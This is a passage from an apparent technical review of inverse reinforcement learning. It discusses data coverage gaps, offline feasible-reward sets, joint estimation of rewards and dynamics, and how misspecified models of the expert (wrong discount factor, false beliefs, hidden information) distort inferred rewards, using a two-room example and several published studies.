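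Another reason for doubt is that the published posterior leaves out the sum over actions, as Ramachandran and Amir's did. A sampler that used it would favour weights that make the Q-values of the recorded pairs as high as possible, whatever the alternatives were worth, and so would favour bonuses over penalties. The inferred weights fit this pattern, with a total of 0.84 on the four bonuses and only 0.16 on the three penalties. Elsewhere the paper describes a likelihood that includes the other actions, so the code may have been correct. Without the code, it is hard to tell whether the weights reflect the clinicians' preferences or result from the error.

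The researchers then measured how often the learned policy chose the same actions as the clinicians in the test set:

| Reward weights | Ventilator | Sedation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inferred | 99.7% | 54.2% | 53.9% |
| All equal | 99.6% | 53.9% | 53.5% |
| Three random sets | 35–46% | 39–54% | 14–24% |

The 99.7 per cent figure is less impressive than it looks, because a rule that always keeps a patient's current ventilator status could do as well. The test set has over 1,000 ten-minute steps per admission, so if the status changes twice during an admission, this rule will agree with the clinicians 99.8 per cent of the time.

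The inferred weights also did almost no better than equal ones, gaining 0.4 percentage points on both decisions together. Yu and colleagues were surprised that such different weights performed so similarly. This suggests that agreement with clinicians barely distinguishes between these two accounts of what clinicians want, although it does rule out some others.

Even perfect agreement would show only that the policy copies clinicians. Where the policy chose a different dose, the record doesn't show how the patient would have responded. Clinicians may also have reacted to things that the record omits. The policy agreed most with treatment that had gone badly. For sedation, it matched 63.4 per cent of decisions for patients who needed the ventilator more than once, but only 44.5 per cent for those who came off it at the first attempt, whom Yu and colleagues labelled as the expert data.

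Leaving out the patients who died makes the policy's safety even harder to judge, because the data then contain few examples of the decisions that matter most. According to the study, its approach outperformed the alternatives on vital signs and on returns to the ventilator, but the published results cover only agreement. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) explains that mistakes in the reward are especially serious here because a policy learned from old records can't safely try new treatments, so its behaviour depends heavily on the reward used in training.

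Templin, Song and colleagues (2026) raise a different objection in *Participatory-informed preference optimization (PiPrO)*, which is that the study assumes all the clinicians share one coherent objective and doesn't include what patients said they wanted. For example, a patient might accept more discomfort to be awake and able to talk to family. Even correctly inferred weights would describe the trade-offs clinicians made, which may not be the ones their patients would have chosen.

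## States and actions missing from the data

The sedation study removed patients who died, but skilled experts' records have gaps even when nobody removes cases. A good driver rarely drifts towards the kerb and almost never steers further that way, so a recording contains little evidence about either. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, Herman and colleagues note that expert records contain only desired behaviour in desired states. Inferring a reward requires comparing the expert's actions with the alternatives, and more skilled experts provide less data about those alternatives.

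### Three gaps

If the optimal expert starts in room B, the data contain only repetitions of (B, stay, B). Room A is then an unvisited state, and "go" from B is an untried action in a visited state. If a camera recorded only which room the expert was in, the data would have a third gap because the actions would be unrecorded.

An untried action is more informative than an unvisited state, because the expert had the chance to take it. The expert's not taking it is evidence that its Q-value is low, but not evidence of where it leads. This is why CSI's classifier could distinguish the expert's actions from the others, but its regression could not, since it had no transitions for the others. An expert who never enters room A makes no choices there, but a Bayesian observer who knows the dynamics can still learn about A, as ValueWalk did about the dangerous cell.

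| Gap | Classifier | Bellman regression | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unvisited state | Predicts from similar states, if there are any | Has no targets there, but may need its value elsewhere | Falls back on the prior, unless known dynamics or shared features link the state to the data |
| Untried action | Gives it a probability near zero, with an unstable logarithm | Has no target for that pair | Lowers its Q-value, but can't divide the blame between reward and consequences |
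| Unrecorded actions | Has no labels to train on | Can estimate the expert's state values for a given state-only reward, but not Q-values | Has no action likelihood |

### Coverage conditions and rare actions

Coverage is the extent to which the data contain the states and actions on which an estimate depends. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* assumes three forms of it in its identification results for GenPQR:

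- In the states that the data cover, the expert takes every action with positive probability.
- The log-probabilities are bounded, so no probability comes arbitrarily close to zero.
- Every next state lies among the states in which the data show the expert choosing.

The optimal expert violates the first two conditions. The third fails if, for example, the data include the noisy expert's actions only in room A. The transition (A, go, B) then leads to a room where the observer lacks the estimate of log π(a|B) that the Bellman equation requires.

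The first two conditions are there because the logarithm magnifies errors in small probabilities. Suppose the expert takes an action with probability p, and the observer estimates p by its share of n visits to the state. The standard error of the estimated log p is about √((1 − p)/(np)), which grows as p shrinks:

| True probability of the action | Visits needed for a standard error of 0.1 | Chance that 100 visits contain no example |
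|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 900 | Less than 0.0001 |
| 0.01 | 9,900 | 0.37 |
| 0.001 | 99,900 | 0.90 |

If an action never appears in the data for a state, its estimated log-probability there is minus infinity. A common fix is to add one imaginary example of each action. If the optimal expert stays in B on all of 100 visits, the estimate for log π(go|B) is then log(1/102) = −4.62. After 10,000 such visits it is −9.21. The estimate keeps falling as visits are added, so a reward computed from it depends partly on the size of the dataset.

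A rare reference action is a bigger problem, because GenPQR can multiply errors in that action's log-probability by 1/(1 − γ). If "stay" is the reference action in A and γ = 0.5, an error of 0.1 in its log-probability becomes an error of 0.2 in the reward for leaving A. With γ = 0.99, the reward error is 10.

Other results need less coverage. Some require only that the extra data include the expert's own state-action pairs. Others replace the yes-or-no coverage condition with a coefficient, such as the C in SCIRL's bound, that grows as coverage worsens and is infinite when coverage fails.

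### Rewards that fit every possible completion of the data

Many rewards fit the expert's behaviour even when the observer knows the dynamics everywhere. When the data cover only some states and actions, the observer also doesn't know which rewards fit. *Offline Inverse RL* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) determines what the observer can still infer from the data. It considers tasks with a fixed number of steps H, a deterministic expert, and two datasets, one from the expert and one from another policy that may explore more.

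Earlier work defined a feasible reward as one that makes the expert's policy optimal in every state. This requires knowing what the expert would do in states it never enters. Lazzati and colleagues instead require only that the expert's return from the starting states be the highest possible, so their definition doesn't depend on what the expert would do in states it never reaches.

To check whether the expert could have done better, the observer must know which states the alternative actions lead to. Even unlimited data from the two policies that generated the data would not show this for actions that neither policy takes. The feasible set of rewards is therefore not learnable in general, but two related sets are. The sub-feasible set contains the rewards that make the expert optimal under every transition model that agrees with the covered data. The super-feasible set contains those that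 do so under at least one such model. The true feasible set lies between them, and Lazzati and colleagues prove that no learnable sets enclose it more tightly.

The two-room example shows how wide the gap can be. If the optimal expert starts in A, the record contains only (A, go, B) and (B, stay, B). Let the reward be 1 for staying in B, 0.3 for staying in A, and 0 for going from either room. Under the true dynamics, the expert acts optimally by giving up 0.3 now to reach B, for a return of 1. But the record is also consistent with a world in which "stay" moves the agent from A to B. In that world, the expert could have collected the 0.3 and still reached B, for a return of 1.3. The reward is therefore in the super-feasible set but not in the sub-feasible one.

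If the only data come from a deterministic expert, every reward in the sub-feasible set gives the expert's action at least as high an immediate reward as any other action in the same state. Lazzati and colleagues call this general result "a bitter lesson". It holds because, in one of the transition models that agree with the data, every untried action leads to the same next states as the expert's action. Future rewards are then equal, so the expert's action can be optimal only if no other action has a higher immediate reward.

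With expert data alone, no reward that involves a short-term sacrifice is certain to fit. One reward that is certain to fit gives 0 for the expert's action and −1 for any other, so an agent maximizes it by copying the expert. A small amount of other data can change which rewards are certain to fit. If the observer knows that staying in A leads back to A, the reward with the sacrifice enters the sub-feasible set.

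### Pessimism about the dynamics

The definitions above use exact transition probabilities for the covered pairs. The first algorithm in the paper, IRLO, replaces them with observed frequencies, so it may wrongly place a reward in the sub-feasible set. The second, PIRLO, is pessimistic and puts a margin of error around the observed frequencies. It accepts a reward as certainly feasible only if the expert is optimal under every transition model within that margin, and rejects a reward only if the expert is optimal under none of them. With high probability, all the rewards it accepts (the inner set) are feasible, and the rewards it does not reject (the outer set) include every feasible one.

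PIRLO tests one candidate reward at a time because an infinite set of rewards can't be listed. It computes the highest and lowest Q-values that the remaining transition models allow, then classifies the reward as feasible, infeasible or undecided. It can therefore be used to check the output of another IRL method, and Lazzati and colleagues demonstrate it on highway-driving data.

For IRLO, the required number of trajectories from the second policy is, up to logarithmic factors, of order

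H³Z(S + log(1/δ)) log(1/δ)/ε²,

plus enough to see every covered combination at least once. Here Z is the number of combinations of state, action and step that the data cover, S is the largest number of covered states at any step, ε is the permitted error and δ the probability of failure. The number of expert trajectories doesn't depend on ε, because the observer only has to see each of the deterministic expert's choices once. If the rarest of these appears in 1 per cent of trajectories, 300 trajectories give a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. PIRLO's guarantee costs an extra term proportional to H⁶, so doubling the length of the task multiplies that term by 64.

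Both algorithms count transitions, so they are model-based. But the bitter lesson follows from what the data contain, so it applies to model-free methods too.

### Grading rewards under partial coverage

Reward compatibility grades a reward by how far the expert's return falls short of the best achievable return under that reward. In their 2025 paper, Lazzati and colleagues extend this measure to recorded data. They prove that even infinitely many trajectories may not determine the shortfall, because the best achievable return may depend on an action nobody took. They therefore report the smallest and largest shortfalls that the data allow.

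In the two rooms, the reward with the sacrifice has a shortfall between 0 and 0.3. A reward of 1 for every action in A and 0 in B has a shortfall between 0 and 1. The observer therefore can't use the expert's record to rule out that the expert prefers room A, since staying there might be impossible. If the observer knew that staying in A leads back to A, the smallest possible shortfall for this reward would rise to 1, which would rule it out.

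Grading also weakens the bitter lesson, because an observer who accepts shortfalls of up to 0.3 can keep the reward with the sacrifice. But the observer then also keeps other rewards that are wrong by the same amount.

The algorithm, CATY-OFF-IRL, estimates the expert's return by averaging over demonstrations. It then plans twice, once with the most favourable outcomes for the uncovered actions and once with the least favourable. The leading terms in its guarantees are:

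| Task | Expert trajectories | Trajectories from the other policy |
|---|---|---|
| Grade one reward | H²/ε² | H⁵/(dε²) |
| Grade every reward | H³SA/ε² | H⁴S/(dε²) |

Here S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and d is the smallest frequency with which the other policy produces any combination it covers. For one reward, ten steps, ε = 1 and d = 0.01, the last column is 10 million trajectories before logarithmic factors. These are upper bounds, and real problems may need far fewer. Unlike PIRLO's guarantee, this one doesn't require the second dataset to contain the expert's actions. It applies only to problems small enough for a table, and Lazzati and colleagues leave an offline version for large state spaces to future work.

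### Estimating rewards and dynamics together

Another response to missing transitions is to infer them from the expert's choices. If a walker always goes around a forest, the record contains no steps through it, but the detour suggests that the forest is slow. Herman and colleagues use this idea by choosing the reward and the transition model that maximise

Σ [log π(a|s) + log P(s'|s, a)]

over the recorded transitions. The second term is ordinary model fitting. The first also depends on the transition model, because the expert plans with it, so the expert's choices can correct the model where direct observations are scarce.

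They tested the method on a grid made from a satellite image. An agent could stay put or try to move in one of four directions. In open cells, a move succeeded with probability 0.8 and otherwise took the agent to one side. In forest cells, it succeeded with probability 0.3 and otherwise left the agent at random in one of the other neighbouring cells or the current one. The agent therefore had to choose between risky short cuts and longer, safer routes. The reward favoured roads and, above all, a goal cell. The expert followed a softmax policy and knew the true dynamics. The method assumed that all forest cells share the same dynamics, as do all open cells, so it had only 45 transition parameters to estimate.

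The joint method predicted new demonstrations better than its two competitors, and from far fewer demonstrations. Its transition model was also more accurate. It also predicted the expert's behaviour best on a second satellite image, using the reward and dynamics learned from the first.

The model-free competitor, relative entropy IRL, did worst, but it had two disadvantages. No trajectories from a second policy existed, so the researchers simulated them using transition probabilities and a policy estimated from the expert's data, which exposed the method to errors in an estimated model. It also doesn't fully account for random transitions, which were the main feature of this environment. The other competitor, maximum causal entropy IRL, is a fairer comparison. It used the same kind of expert but fixed its transition model before fitting the reward, and it also did worse than joint estimation.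 The experiment is good evidence for estimating the reward and transition model together rather than in two steps, but much weaker evidence against model-free methods.

Joint estimation of the reward and the dynamics has its own ambiguity. The walker may avoid the forest because it is slow to cross or because the walker dislikes trees. Similarly, in the two-room world, the reward that GenPQR infers from the noisy expert's choices depends on whether the door is locked. Distinguishing between such explanations requires recorded transitions or assumptions about the dynamics.

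### Planning cautiously in a learned model

Zeng, Li and colleagues, in *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models* (2023), first fit a transition model P̂ to all the available transitions, whoever produced them. They then look for the reward that makes the expert's actions most likely, assuming that the expert plans cautiously in P̂, maximising reward plus entropy minus a penalty wherever P̂ is uncertain. In practice, several neural networks predict the next state, and the penalty is the largest variance that any of them predicts.

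To make the search manageable, they replace the likelihood L with a simpler objective L̂, the expert's discounted reward (including the penalty) minus the soft value of the starting state. The difference satisfies

|L − L̂| ≤ γC/(1 − γ) · E[Σ_s' |P(s'|s, a) − P̂(s'|s, a)|],

where C is a constant and the average is over the expert's state-action pairs. Errors in the model elsewhere don't appear in the bound. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the transition data need to cover only what the expert does.

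This result doesn't conflict with the bitter lesson because the two concern different goals. Covering the expert's state-action pairs is enough for a good fit, but ruling out rival rewards takes data on the alternatives. The likelihood L assumes that the expert plans in P̂ with the penalty, and a reward that nearly maximises L explains the expert's recorded choices well under that assumption. That reward may still differ from what the expert wants, since even the log-policy reward can explain those choices.

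The experiments used three simulated robots and 5,000 expert demonstrations. The transition data came either from a mediocre policy ("medium") or from a mixture that also contained expert transitions ("medium-expert"). The table gives average returns for the new method, behavioural cloning, ValueDICE and CLARE, an earlier model-based method:

| Robot | Transition data | Zeng and colleagues | Cloning | ValueDICE | CLARE | Expert |
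|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Medium | 2,453 | 2,801 | 3,073 | 3,015 | 3,512 |
| Hopper | Medium-expert | 3,347 | 2,801 | 3,073 | 3,350 | 3,512 |
| Half-cheetah | Medium | 7,641 | 4,472 | 1,125 | 841 | 12,175 |
| Half-cheetah | Medium-expert | 11,231 | 4,472 | 1,125 | 623 | 12,175 |
| Walker | Medium | 3,989 | 2,329 | 3,191 | 237 | 5,384 |
| Walker | Medium-expert | 4,201 | 2,329 | 3,191 | 960 | 5,384 |

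Results on a third dataset were similar, with the new method doing best on the half-cheetah and the walker but not on the hopper. Coverage clearly helped, since adding expert transitions raised the half-cheetah score from 63 to 92 per cent of the expert's. Cloning and ValueDICE used only the demonstrations, so part of the new method's advantage over them comes from extra data. On the hopper with medium data, the learned model led to a worse result than cloning, which uses no model.

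### How accurate the expert's own model is

An expert plans with beliefs about the dynamics, and these may be wrong. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, infer those beliefs together with the reward. Their prior favours beliefs that agree with the recorded transitions, which leads to maximising the average of

log π(a|s) + λ log P̂(s'|s, a).

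The number λ represents how accurate the observer thinks the expert's model is. The method returns only the most probable reward and model, so despite its name it does not measure uncertainty.

With a small λ, the algorithm can explain a choice by changing the dynamics instead of the reward. Wei and colleagues show this on a 5 by 5 grid where an expert walks from one corner to the opposite one and diagonal moves are impossible. They expressed each reward as a probability that a cell is the target, so the correct answer was 1 for the goal corner:

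| Method | Probability given to the goal corner |
|---|---|
| Transition model fitted first, then the reward | 0.36 |
| Joint estimation, λ = 0.001 | 0.21 |
| Joint estimation, λ = 0.5 | 0.43 |
| Joint estimation, λ = 10 | 0.41 |

With λ = 0.001, simulated walks in the learned model contained many impossible diagonal steps, most of them towards the goal. The model therefore overstated how well the expert's actions work. Wei and colleagues describe this setting as roughly equivalent to the method of Herman and colleagues, which has no such prior. Joint estimation therefore seems to improve on two separate steps only if it is strongly tied to the recorded transitions.

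A large λ also makes the objective approximately equal to the expert's return in the real environment minus the learner's value in the learned model. The algorithm adjusts both the reward and the model to maximise this difference. The model has to match the transitions in the data, but elsewhere the algorithm can increase the objective by changing the model to lower the learner's value. This makes the model pessimistic outside the data without a separate penalty for uncertainty.

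Wei and colleagues also bound the difference between the learner's and the expert's returns in the real environment:

ε_π/(1 − γ) + γ(C + 1)R√(2ε_P)/(1 − γ)².

The errors ε_π and ε_P measure how badly the learned policy and the learned model predict the expert's data, and R limits the size of the rewards. C limits how much more often the learner visits any state-action pair than the expert does. With γ = 0.99, the bound multiplies the policy error by 100, while the model-error term has a factor of nearly 10,000. If the learner visits pairs that the expert never visits, C is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing.

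On the same three robots, with ten expert trajectories, two versions of the method did better than the alternatives in six of nine settings and nearly matched the best in two more. In the ninth, the half-cheetah with little expert-like behaviour in its dataset, the method of Zeng and colleagues was clearly better. Wei and colleagues suggest that their worst-case model was too conservative there. They took the competitors' scores from the earlier paper instead of rerunning the methods. The version that follows the joint objective more exactly was unstable in training, alternating between nearly optimal and middling performance.

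### Errors in the model become errors in the reward

A dynamics model can offer a principled way to fill gaps in the data, but it does so by extrapolation, and a wrong guess about the dynamics changes the inferred reward.

In the five recorded visits to A, going is better than staying by d/2 under the true dynamics, where d is the reward in B minus the reward in A. The data fit best at d = 2.77. Now suppose the observer estimates where staying in A leads from the one recorded example, plus one imaginary example of it leading to each room. This common precaution, called smoothing, gives staying in A a one-third chance of leading to B. Going is then better by only d/3, so d has to rise by 50 per cent, to 4.16, to explain the same choices, which overstates the expert's preference for B.

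Model-free methods share this problem, because they also have to estimate the values of unfamiliar pairs. A model has the advantage that people can inspect its predictions. Anyone who looks at the simulated walks of Wei and colleagues can see that the diagonal steps in them are impossible, but nobody can tell from a Q-value alone that it is too high for the same reason.

### Records of states without actions

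A video of a driver may show the car's path (the states) but not how the driver used the pedals (the actions). Methods that match returns, such as the projection algorithm, f-IRL and successor feature matching, can use such a record if the reward depends only on the state, because the expert's feature expectations can then be estimated from states alone.

The learner still has to find out which states its own policy leads to. A sequence of states doesn't show which action caused each move, so the learner also needs either an environment to act in or transitions from another source that include the actions.

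SCIRL, GenPQR, AVRIL and the other methods that classify or score the expert's actions can't use a film that shows only states, because they require the action taken in each state. Maximum likelihood can do without the actions when the expert is softmax and the reward is w·φ(s). The gradient of the discounted likelihood is then μ_E − μ(π_w), and neither term contains a recorded action. An observer with a simulator could therefore follow this gradient without being able to compute the likelihood itself. The gradient of L̂ in the work of Zeng and colleagues has the same form, with the learned model in place of the simulator.

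If the observer knows the dynamics, there is also a likelihood for the states themselves:

P(s'|s) = Σ_a π(a|s) P(s'|s, a).

Suppose the door sticks one time in four and the noisy expert tries to leave A with probability 0.8. The film then shows the expert still in A after 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 40 per cent of steps. An observer who knows how often the door sticks can recover the 0.8, but one who thinks it always opens would conclude that the expert tries to leave only 60 per cent of the time. If the door is locked, the film looks the same whatever the expert tries.

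## When the expert does not choose as the method assumes

Inferring a reward requires assumptions about the expert, even with a complete record of states, actions and next states. Fitted and Bayesian methods assume that the expert pursues one stable reward and chooses optimally or by the Boltzmann rule. They also assume that the expert discounts the future as the observer supposes, knows the true dynamics, and bases its choices on the recorded states. When one of these assumptions is false, a method usually still returns a reward, with no warning.

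### Changing goals

Suppose an expert prefers room A in the morning and room B in the afternoon, and always plans as if the current preference were permanent. The preferred room gives 4 more reward per step than the other. With β = 1, the expert heads for the preferred room with probability 0.88. Most visits to A then happen in the morning and most visits to B in the afternoon, so in data pooled over the whole day, the expert leaves each room only 21 per cent of the time. A reward that is equal in both rooms and subtracts 1.32 for every move reproduces these frequencies exactly. Inferring this reward would mistake the expert's strong but changing preference for indifference between the rooms and a dislike of moving.

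Adding the time of day to the state solves the problem, if the observer knows to include it. Methods that sort demonstrations into groups and infer a separate reward for each group can also help, if the goal doesn't change partway through a demonstration.

### Mistakes that repeat

Rawat and Rust remark that programs such as AlphaZero beat every human at chess and Go, so people are evidently not perfect optimisers. The Boltzmann rule allows for mistakes, but it treats them as random and assumes that serious ones are rarer than minor ones. People also make the same serious mistake repeatedly. Suppose a chess player has two plausible moves in a position and nine times in ten picks the one that loses the queen. With β = 1, the observer has to give that move a Q-value 2.2 higher than the alternative, as if the player wanted to lose the queen. Seeing more such games makes the observer more confident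 in this estimate.

Attitudes to risk cause a similar error. A driver may choose a road that always takes 40 minutes over one that averages 35 but sometimes takes 90. An observer who assumes that the driver maximises expected return must attribute the choice to some other drawback of the road that is faster on average.

One way to handle this is to build known biases into the model of the expert. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes work by Singh and colleagues on risk-sensitive experts. It also describes an attempt by Shah and colleagues to learn the expert's pattern of mistakes from data, separately from the reward. They concluded that this approach faces serious practical difficulties.

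A wrong value of β does much less harm. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, point out that it only multiplies the inferred reward by a constant, so it never changes how that reward ranks policies. This holds only if β is the same in every state. If a surgeon is more careful when operating than when doing paperwork, a single β will understate how much the paperwork matters to the surgeon relative to the operations.

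### The wrong discount factor

The discount factor determines how much of a choice the observer attributes to future rewards. For the noisy expert in the two rooms, with the reward for "stay" fixed at zero, the observer infers a reward for going from A of 2.89 assuming γ = 0.5, 2.95 assuming γ = 0.51, and 14.9 assuming γ = 0.9. If the true value is 0.5, an observer who assumes 0.9 will predict that the expert almost never chooses "stay" in A once the door is locked, when the correct frequency under this normalisation is one time in twenty.

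People may not have a constant discount factor. Many behavioural studies suggest that people discount hyperbolically, so a one-day delay matters more if it starts today than if it starts in a month. With a weight of 1/(1 + t) on a reward t days away, a person prefers 10 today to 15 tomorrow (10 against 7.5) but prefers 15 in 31 days to 10 in 30 days (0.47 against 0.32). No fixed γ produces both choices. A method that assumes a fixed γ can fit both only by adjusting the reward, perhaps by adding a bonus for being paid today.

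Evans and colleagues have adapted IRL to an approximation of hyperbolic discounting. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Abbring and Daljord that a constant discount factor can be identified from behaviour, given correct beliefs about the dynamics and certain restrictions on the reward. They also cite Yao and colleagues, who show that both the rewards and the discount factors can be identified by observing experts with different planning horizons.

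### False beliefs about the dynamics

Rawat and Rust find that model-free IRL implicitly assumes what economists call "rational expectations", meaning that people's beliefs about what will happen match the true probabilities. It does so by using the recorded next states in place of the ones the expert expected.

Suppose a record contains the first choices of many newcomers to room A. They would love to be in room B, but they think the door to it is locked, and pushing it takes effort that lowers their reward by 1. They believe that pushing and staying lead to the same future, so they push with probability 0.27. The record shows that the door opens every time they push. Now suppose an observer assumes that the newcomers knew the door worked. If the observer also assumes that their reward depends only on the room, the observer will infer that the reward per step is 2 lower in B than in A. If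 the observer allows for the effort instead, the observer will infer that the newcomers are indifferent between the rooms. Neither inference depends on how much the newcomers want to be in B.

Less extreme beliefs also distort the reward. Let d again be the reward in B minus the reward in A, and suppose the expert thinks that the door opens with probability p when it actually always opens. Solving the Bellman equation with the expert's beliefs shows that heading for B is better than the alternative by pd/(1 + p), from either room. An observer who assumes p = 1 sets this gap equal to d/2. For an expert with d = 5, the results are:

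| Expert's belief that the door opens | Probability of heading for B | Inferred d |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 0.84 | 3.3 |
| 0.25 | 0.73 | 2 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 |

In every row but the last, the observer correctly identifies the expert's favourite room and only underestimates how strongly the expert prefers it. That is enough for planning when only the room matters, but not when the observer has to weigh being in B against effort or danger.

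Rational expectations are more plausible for some experts than others. A manager who has replaced hundreds of engines probably has a good idea of how they wear out. But long experience doesn't guarantee accurate beliefs, because some false beliefs keep people from testing them. A person who is sure that a door is locked never tries it, and so never finds out that it's unlocked.

An explicit transition model doesn't remove the assumption by itself. Rawat and Rust note that economists who first estimate the dynamics from the data and then plan with them also assume rational expectations. With an explicit model, however, the observer can model the expert as believing in dynamics that differ from the true ones. Methods that estimate the reward and the expert's beliefs together do this, but they must then separate the effects of the two on the expert's choices. In the two rooms, the policy's two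 independent numbers would have to determine nine unknowns: the discount factor, four rewards and four beliefs about where actions lead.

Wei and colleagues acknowledge that, without a prior on beliefs, an observer can't distinguish a high reward from falsely optimistic beliefs. They say that their prior, which favours beliefs that agree with the recorded transitions, reduces this problem to some extent. But when the expert's beliefs are false, the prior favours the wrong explanation. An expert with d = 5 who thinks the door opens one time in four behaves exactly like an expert with d = 2 who knows that it always opens. Because the door always opens in the record, any positive weight on agreement selects d = 2 if the prior on rewards is flat, which is the same wrong answer that a model-free method gives. With no weight on agreement, nothing favours either explanation.

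Outside information can separate beliefs from rewards. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis in which Anderson and colleagues treated the reward as known, with 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. With the reward fixed and some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, they could infer what servers believed about how serve direction affects their chance of winning. They concluded that distorted beliefs explain the servers' suboptimal play. This reverses the usual IRL problem, and it works because nobody doubts that the players want to win.

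Another test is to change the expert's beliefs. If someone convinces both experts in the two rooms that the door always opens, the one with d = 5 will start heading for B with probability 0.92, while the one with d = 2 will keep heading for B with probability 0.73. An observer who has only old records can't run this test.

### Information missing from the record

A doctor at the bedside sees things that are not in the chart. Suppose half of the patients with a certain chart entry are severely ill and half are mildly ill, and only the doctor can tell them apart. A drug lowers the death rate of severe patients from 60 to 40 per cent and does not change the death rate of mild patients, which is 5 per cent. The doctor gives it to 90 per cent of severe patients and 10 per cent of mild ones.

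In the records, 36.5 per cent of treated patients die, compared with 10.5 per cent of untreated ones. The drug appears to more than triple the risk of death, yet the doctor gives it half the time. If the observer assumes the doctor follows the Boltzmann rule and cares only about survival, the fitted weight on survival is zero. If the observer lets the reward also depend on the treatment, the doctor appears to like giving the drug enough to accept 26 extra deaths per hundred patients treated.

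The random extra payoffs in the economists' version of the softmax model are a form of private information. The model assumes conditional independence, meaning that, given the recorded state, each payoff is independent of earlier ones and affects the next state only through the action. A doctor's passing mood might fit this assumption. The unrecorded severity of an illness violates both parts of it, because severity lasts from one decision to the next and affects whether the patient survives. Rawat and Rust call the assumption restrictive and say it is made for computational convenience. Some methods allow private information to persist, including Bayesian ones that simulate the missing variables along with the unknown rewards, but they need much more computation.

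The expert may also know less than the record contains, for instance if a doctor never opened a test result. Hoiles and colleagues, whose work Rawat and Rust describe, model people for whom learning about the state before acting has a cost. Their method infers this cost together with the reward, and they applied it to YouTube comments.

### When small errors have large effects

All assumptions about people are at least slightly wrong, so it matters whether a small error in the model of the expert causes only a small error in the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate study this for an observer who has unlimited data and finds a reward that explains the expert's policy perfectly under the assumed model. They measure the distance between the inferred and true rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, after removing differences that don't affect the ranking of policies, such as shaping and scale. A distance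 of 0 means the two rewards rank all policies identically, and 1 means they rank them in the opposite order. Almost all pairs of rewards are about 0.5 apart, so an observer who guessed would get an error of roughly 0.5.

They prove that no guarantee below 0.5 is possible if the assumed discount factor differs at all from the expert's, or if there is any error in the assumed dynamics. These results cover optimal experts and both common types of softmax expert.

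The two rooms show why a tiny error in γ can matter. We can change any reward by adding −500 for moving from A to B, 500 for staying in B and 1,000 for moving from B to A. At γ = 0.5 this is potential-based shaping, so behaviour doesn't change. At γ = 0.51 the additions no longer cancel, and the agent behaves as if 10 were added to the reward for every step that ends in B. If we reverse the signs of the additions, it behaves as if 10 were subtracted instead. The two changed rewards therefore lead to the same behaviour at γ = 0.5 and to nearly opposite behaviour at γ = 0.51. A smaller error in γ has the same effect if the additions are larger.

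Skalse and Abate illustrate errors in the dynamics with a slippery grid, where trying to move right leads right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. One reward might give 1 for each of these outcomes, and another −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1 on the slippery grid. If the grid isn't slippery, moving right gets 1 under the first reward and −1 under the second. This example depends on rewards that vary with the next state, which most fitted methods don't allow. But shaping terms also depend on the dynamics, so rewards of the form r(s, a) have the same weakness here as they do with the discount factor.

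Another theorem shows that no model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward can guarantee an error below 1 when the policy is slightly off, whether from a slightly wrong choice rule or from limited data. When an expert is almost indifferent, for example, a very small change in the action probabilities can reverse the apparent preference. Requiring rewards to have a certain size doesn't help, because a large reward can consist almost entirely of shaping, with only a tiny part that affects behaviour.

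These are worst-case results. Skalse and Abate note that one bad pair of rewards is enough to rule out a guarantee, even if most rewards cause no trouble, and that restricting the permitted rewards might avoid the problem. An anchor can serve as such a restriction, but it helps only if the expert's true reward satisfies it. Fixing "stay" at zero makes the large cancelling additions impossible, which is why changing γ from 0.50 to 0.51 moved the reward for going from A by only 0.06.

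In 2021, Lawrence Chan and colleagues ran experiments with several models of the expert from behavioural psychology. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, they found that a wrong model can cause large errors in the reward, but that the errors can shrink as the model improves. Improving the model is therefore worthwhile in practice, even though the theorems don't guarantee that it will help.

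Hong and colleagues analysed the same question in 2022 assuming strong log-concavity, which means that one reward fits best and the fit worsens at least at a certain rate as the reward moves away from it. Under this assumption, small changes in behaviour move the best-fitting reward only a little. Skalse and Abate object that most real problems have no single best-fitting reward. They also object to measuring error by the ordinary distance between reward vectors, because two rewards can be very close and still rank all policies in opposite orders.

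Villin and colleagues later gave a more encouraging bound. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that a reward close to the expert's own would explain the expert's behaviour. The inferred reward then transfers to new dynamics about as well as the expert's own behaviour does, apart from an estimation error that shrinks with more data. This is consistent with the negative theorems, because Skalse and Abate show that the Boltzmann model is robust to exactly those experts who behave like a Boltzmann expert with a nearby reward, which is essentially what the bound assumes. The newcomers at the door don't meet this assumption, because the reward that explains their choices has the wrong sign.

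### Why a good fit is no test

A false assumption about how the expert chooses need not produce a poor fit. The reward log π(a|s) reproduces any policy that gives every action some probability, whatever the expert's reasons for following it. The expert with different goals in the morning and afternoon, the newcomers and the doctor therefore all have Boltzmann explanations that match their action frequencies exactly. Predicting new choices from the same environment doesn't reveal the error either, because a wrong explanation with the right frequencies predicts them as well as the correct one.

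*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* distinguishes two kinds of misspecification. Statistical misspecification means that the chosen classifier or regression can't represent the right answer, which a more flexible network may fix. Behavioural misspecification means that the expert doesn't choose as the model assumes. In that case GenPQR still returns a well-defined reward, but it need not be the expert's. The paper's error bounds cover only statistical misspecification.

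*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a bound that allows for a wrong model. It limits how far the fitted distribution can be from the true distribution of the data, measured by squared Hellinger distance. The limit is twice the divergence between the true distribution and one that the model allows, plus terms for approximation and limited data. This is a guarantee about fit. For the expert who thinks the door opens one time in four, the divergence is zero, because a Boltzmann expert with correct beliefs and d = 2 produces the same data.

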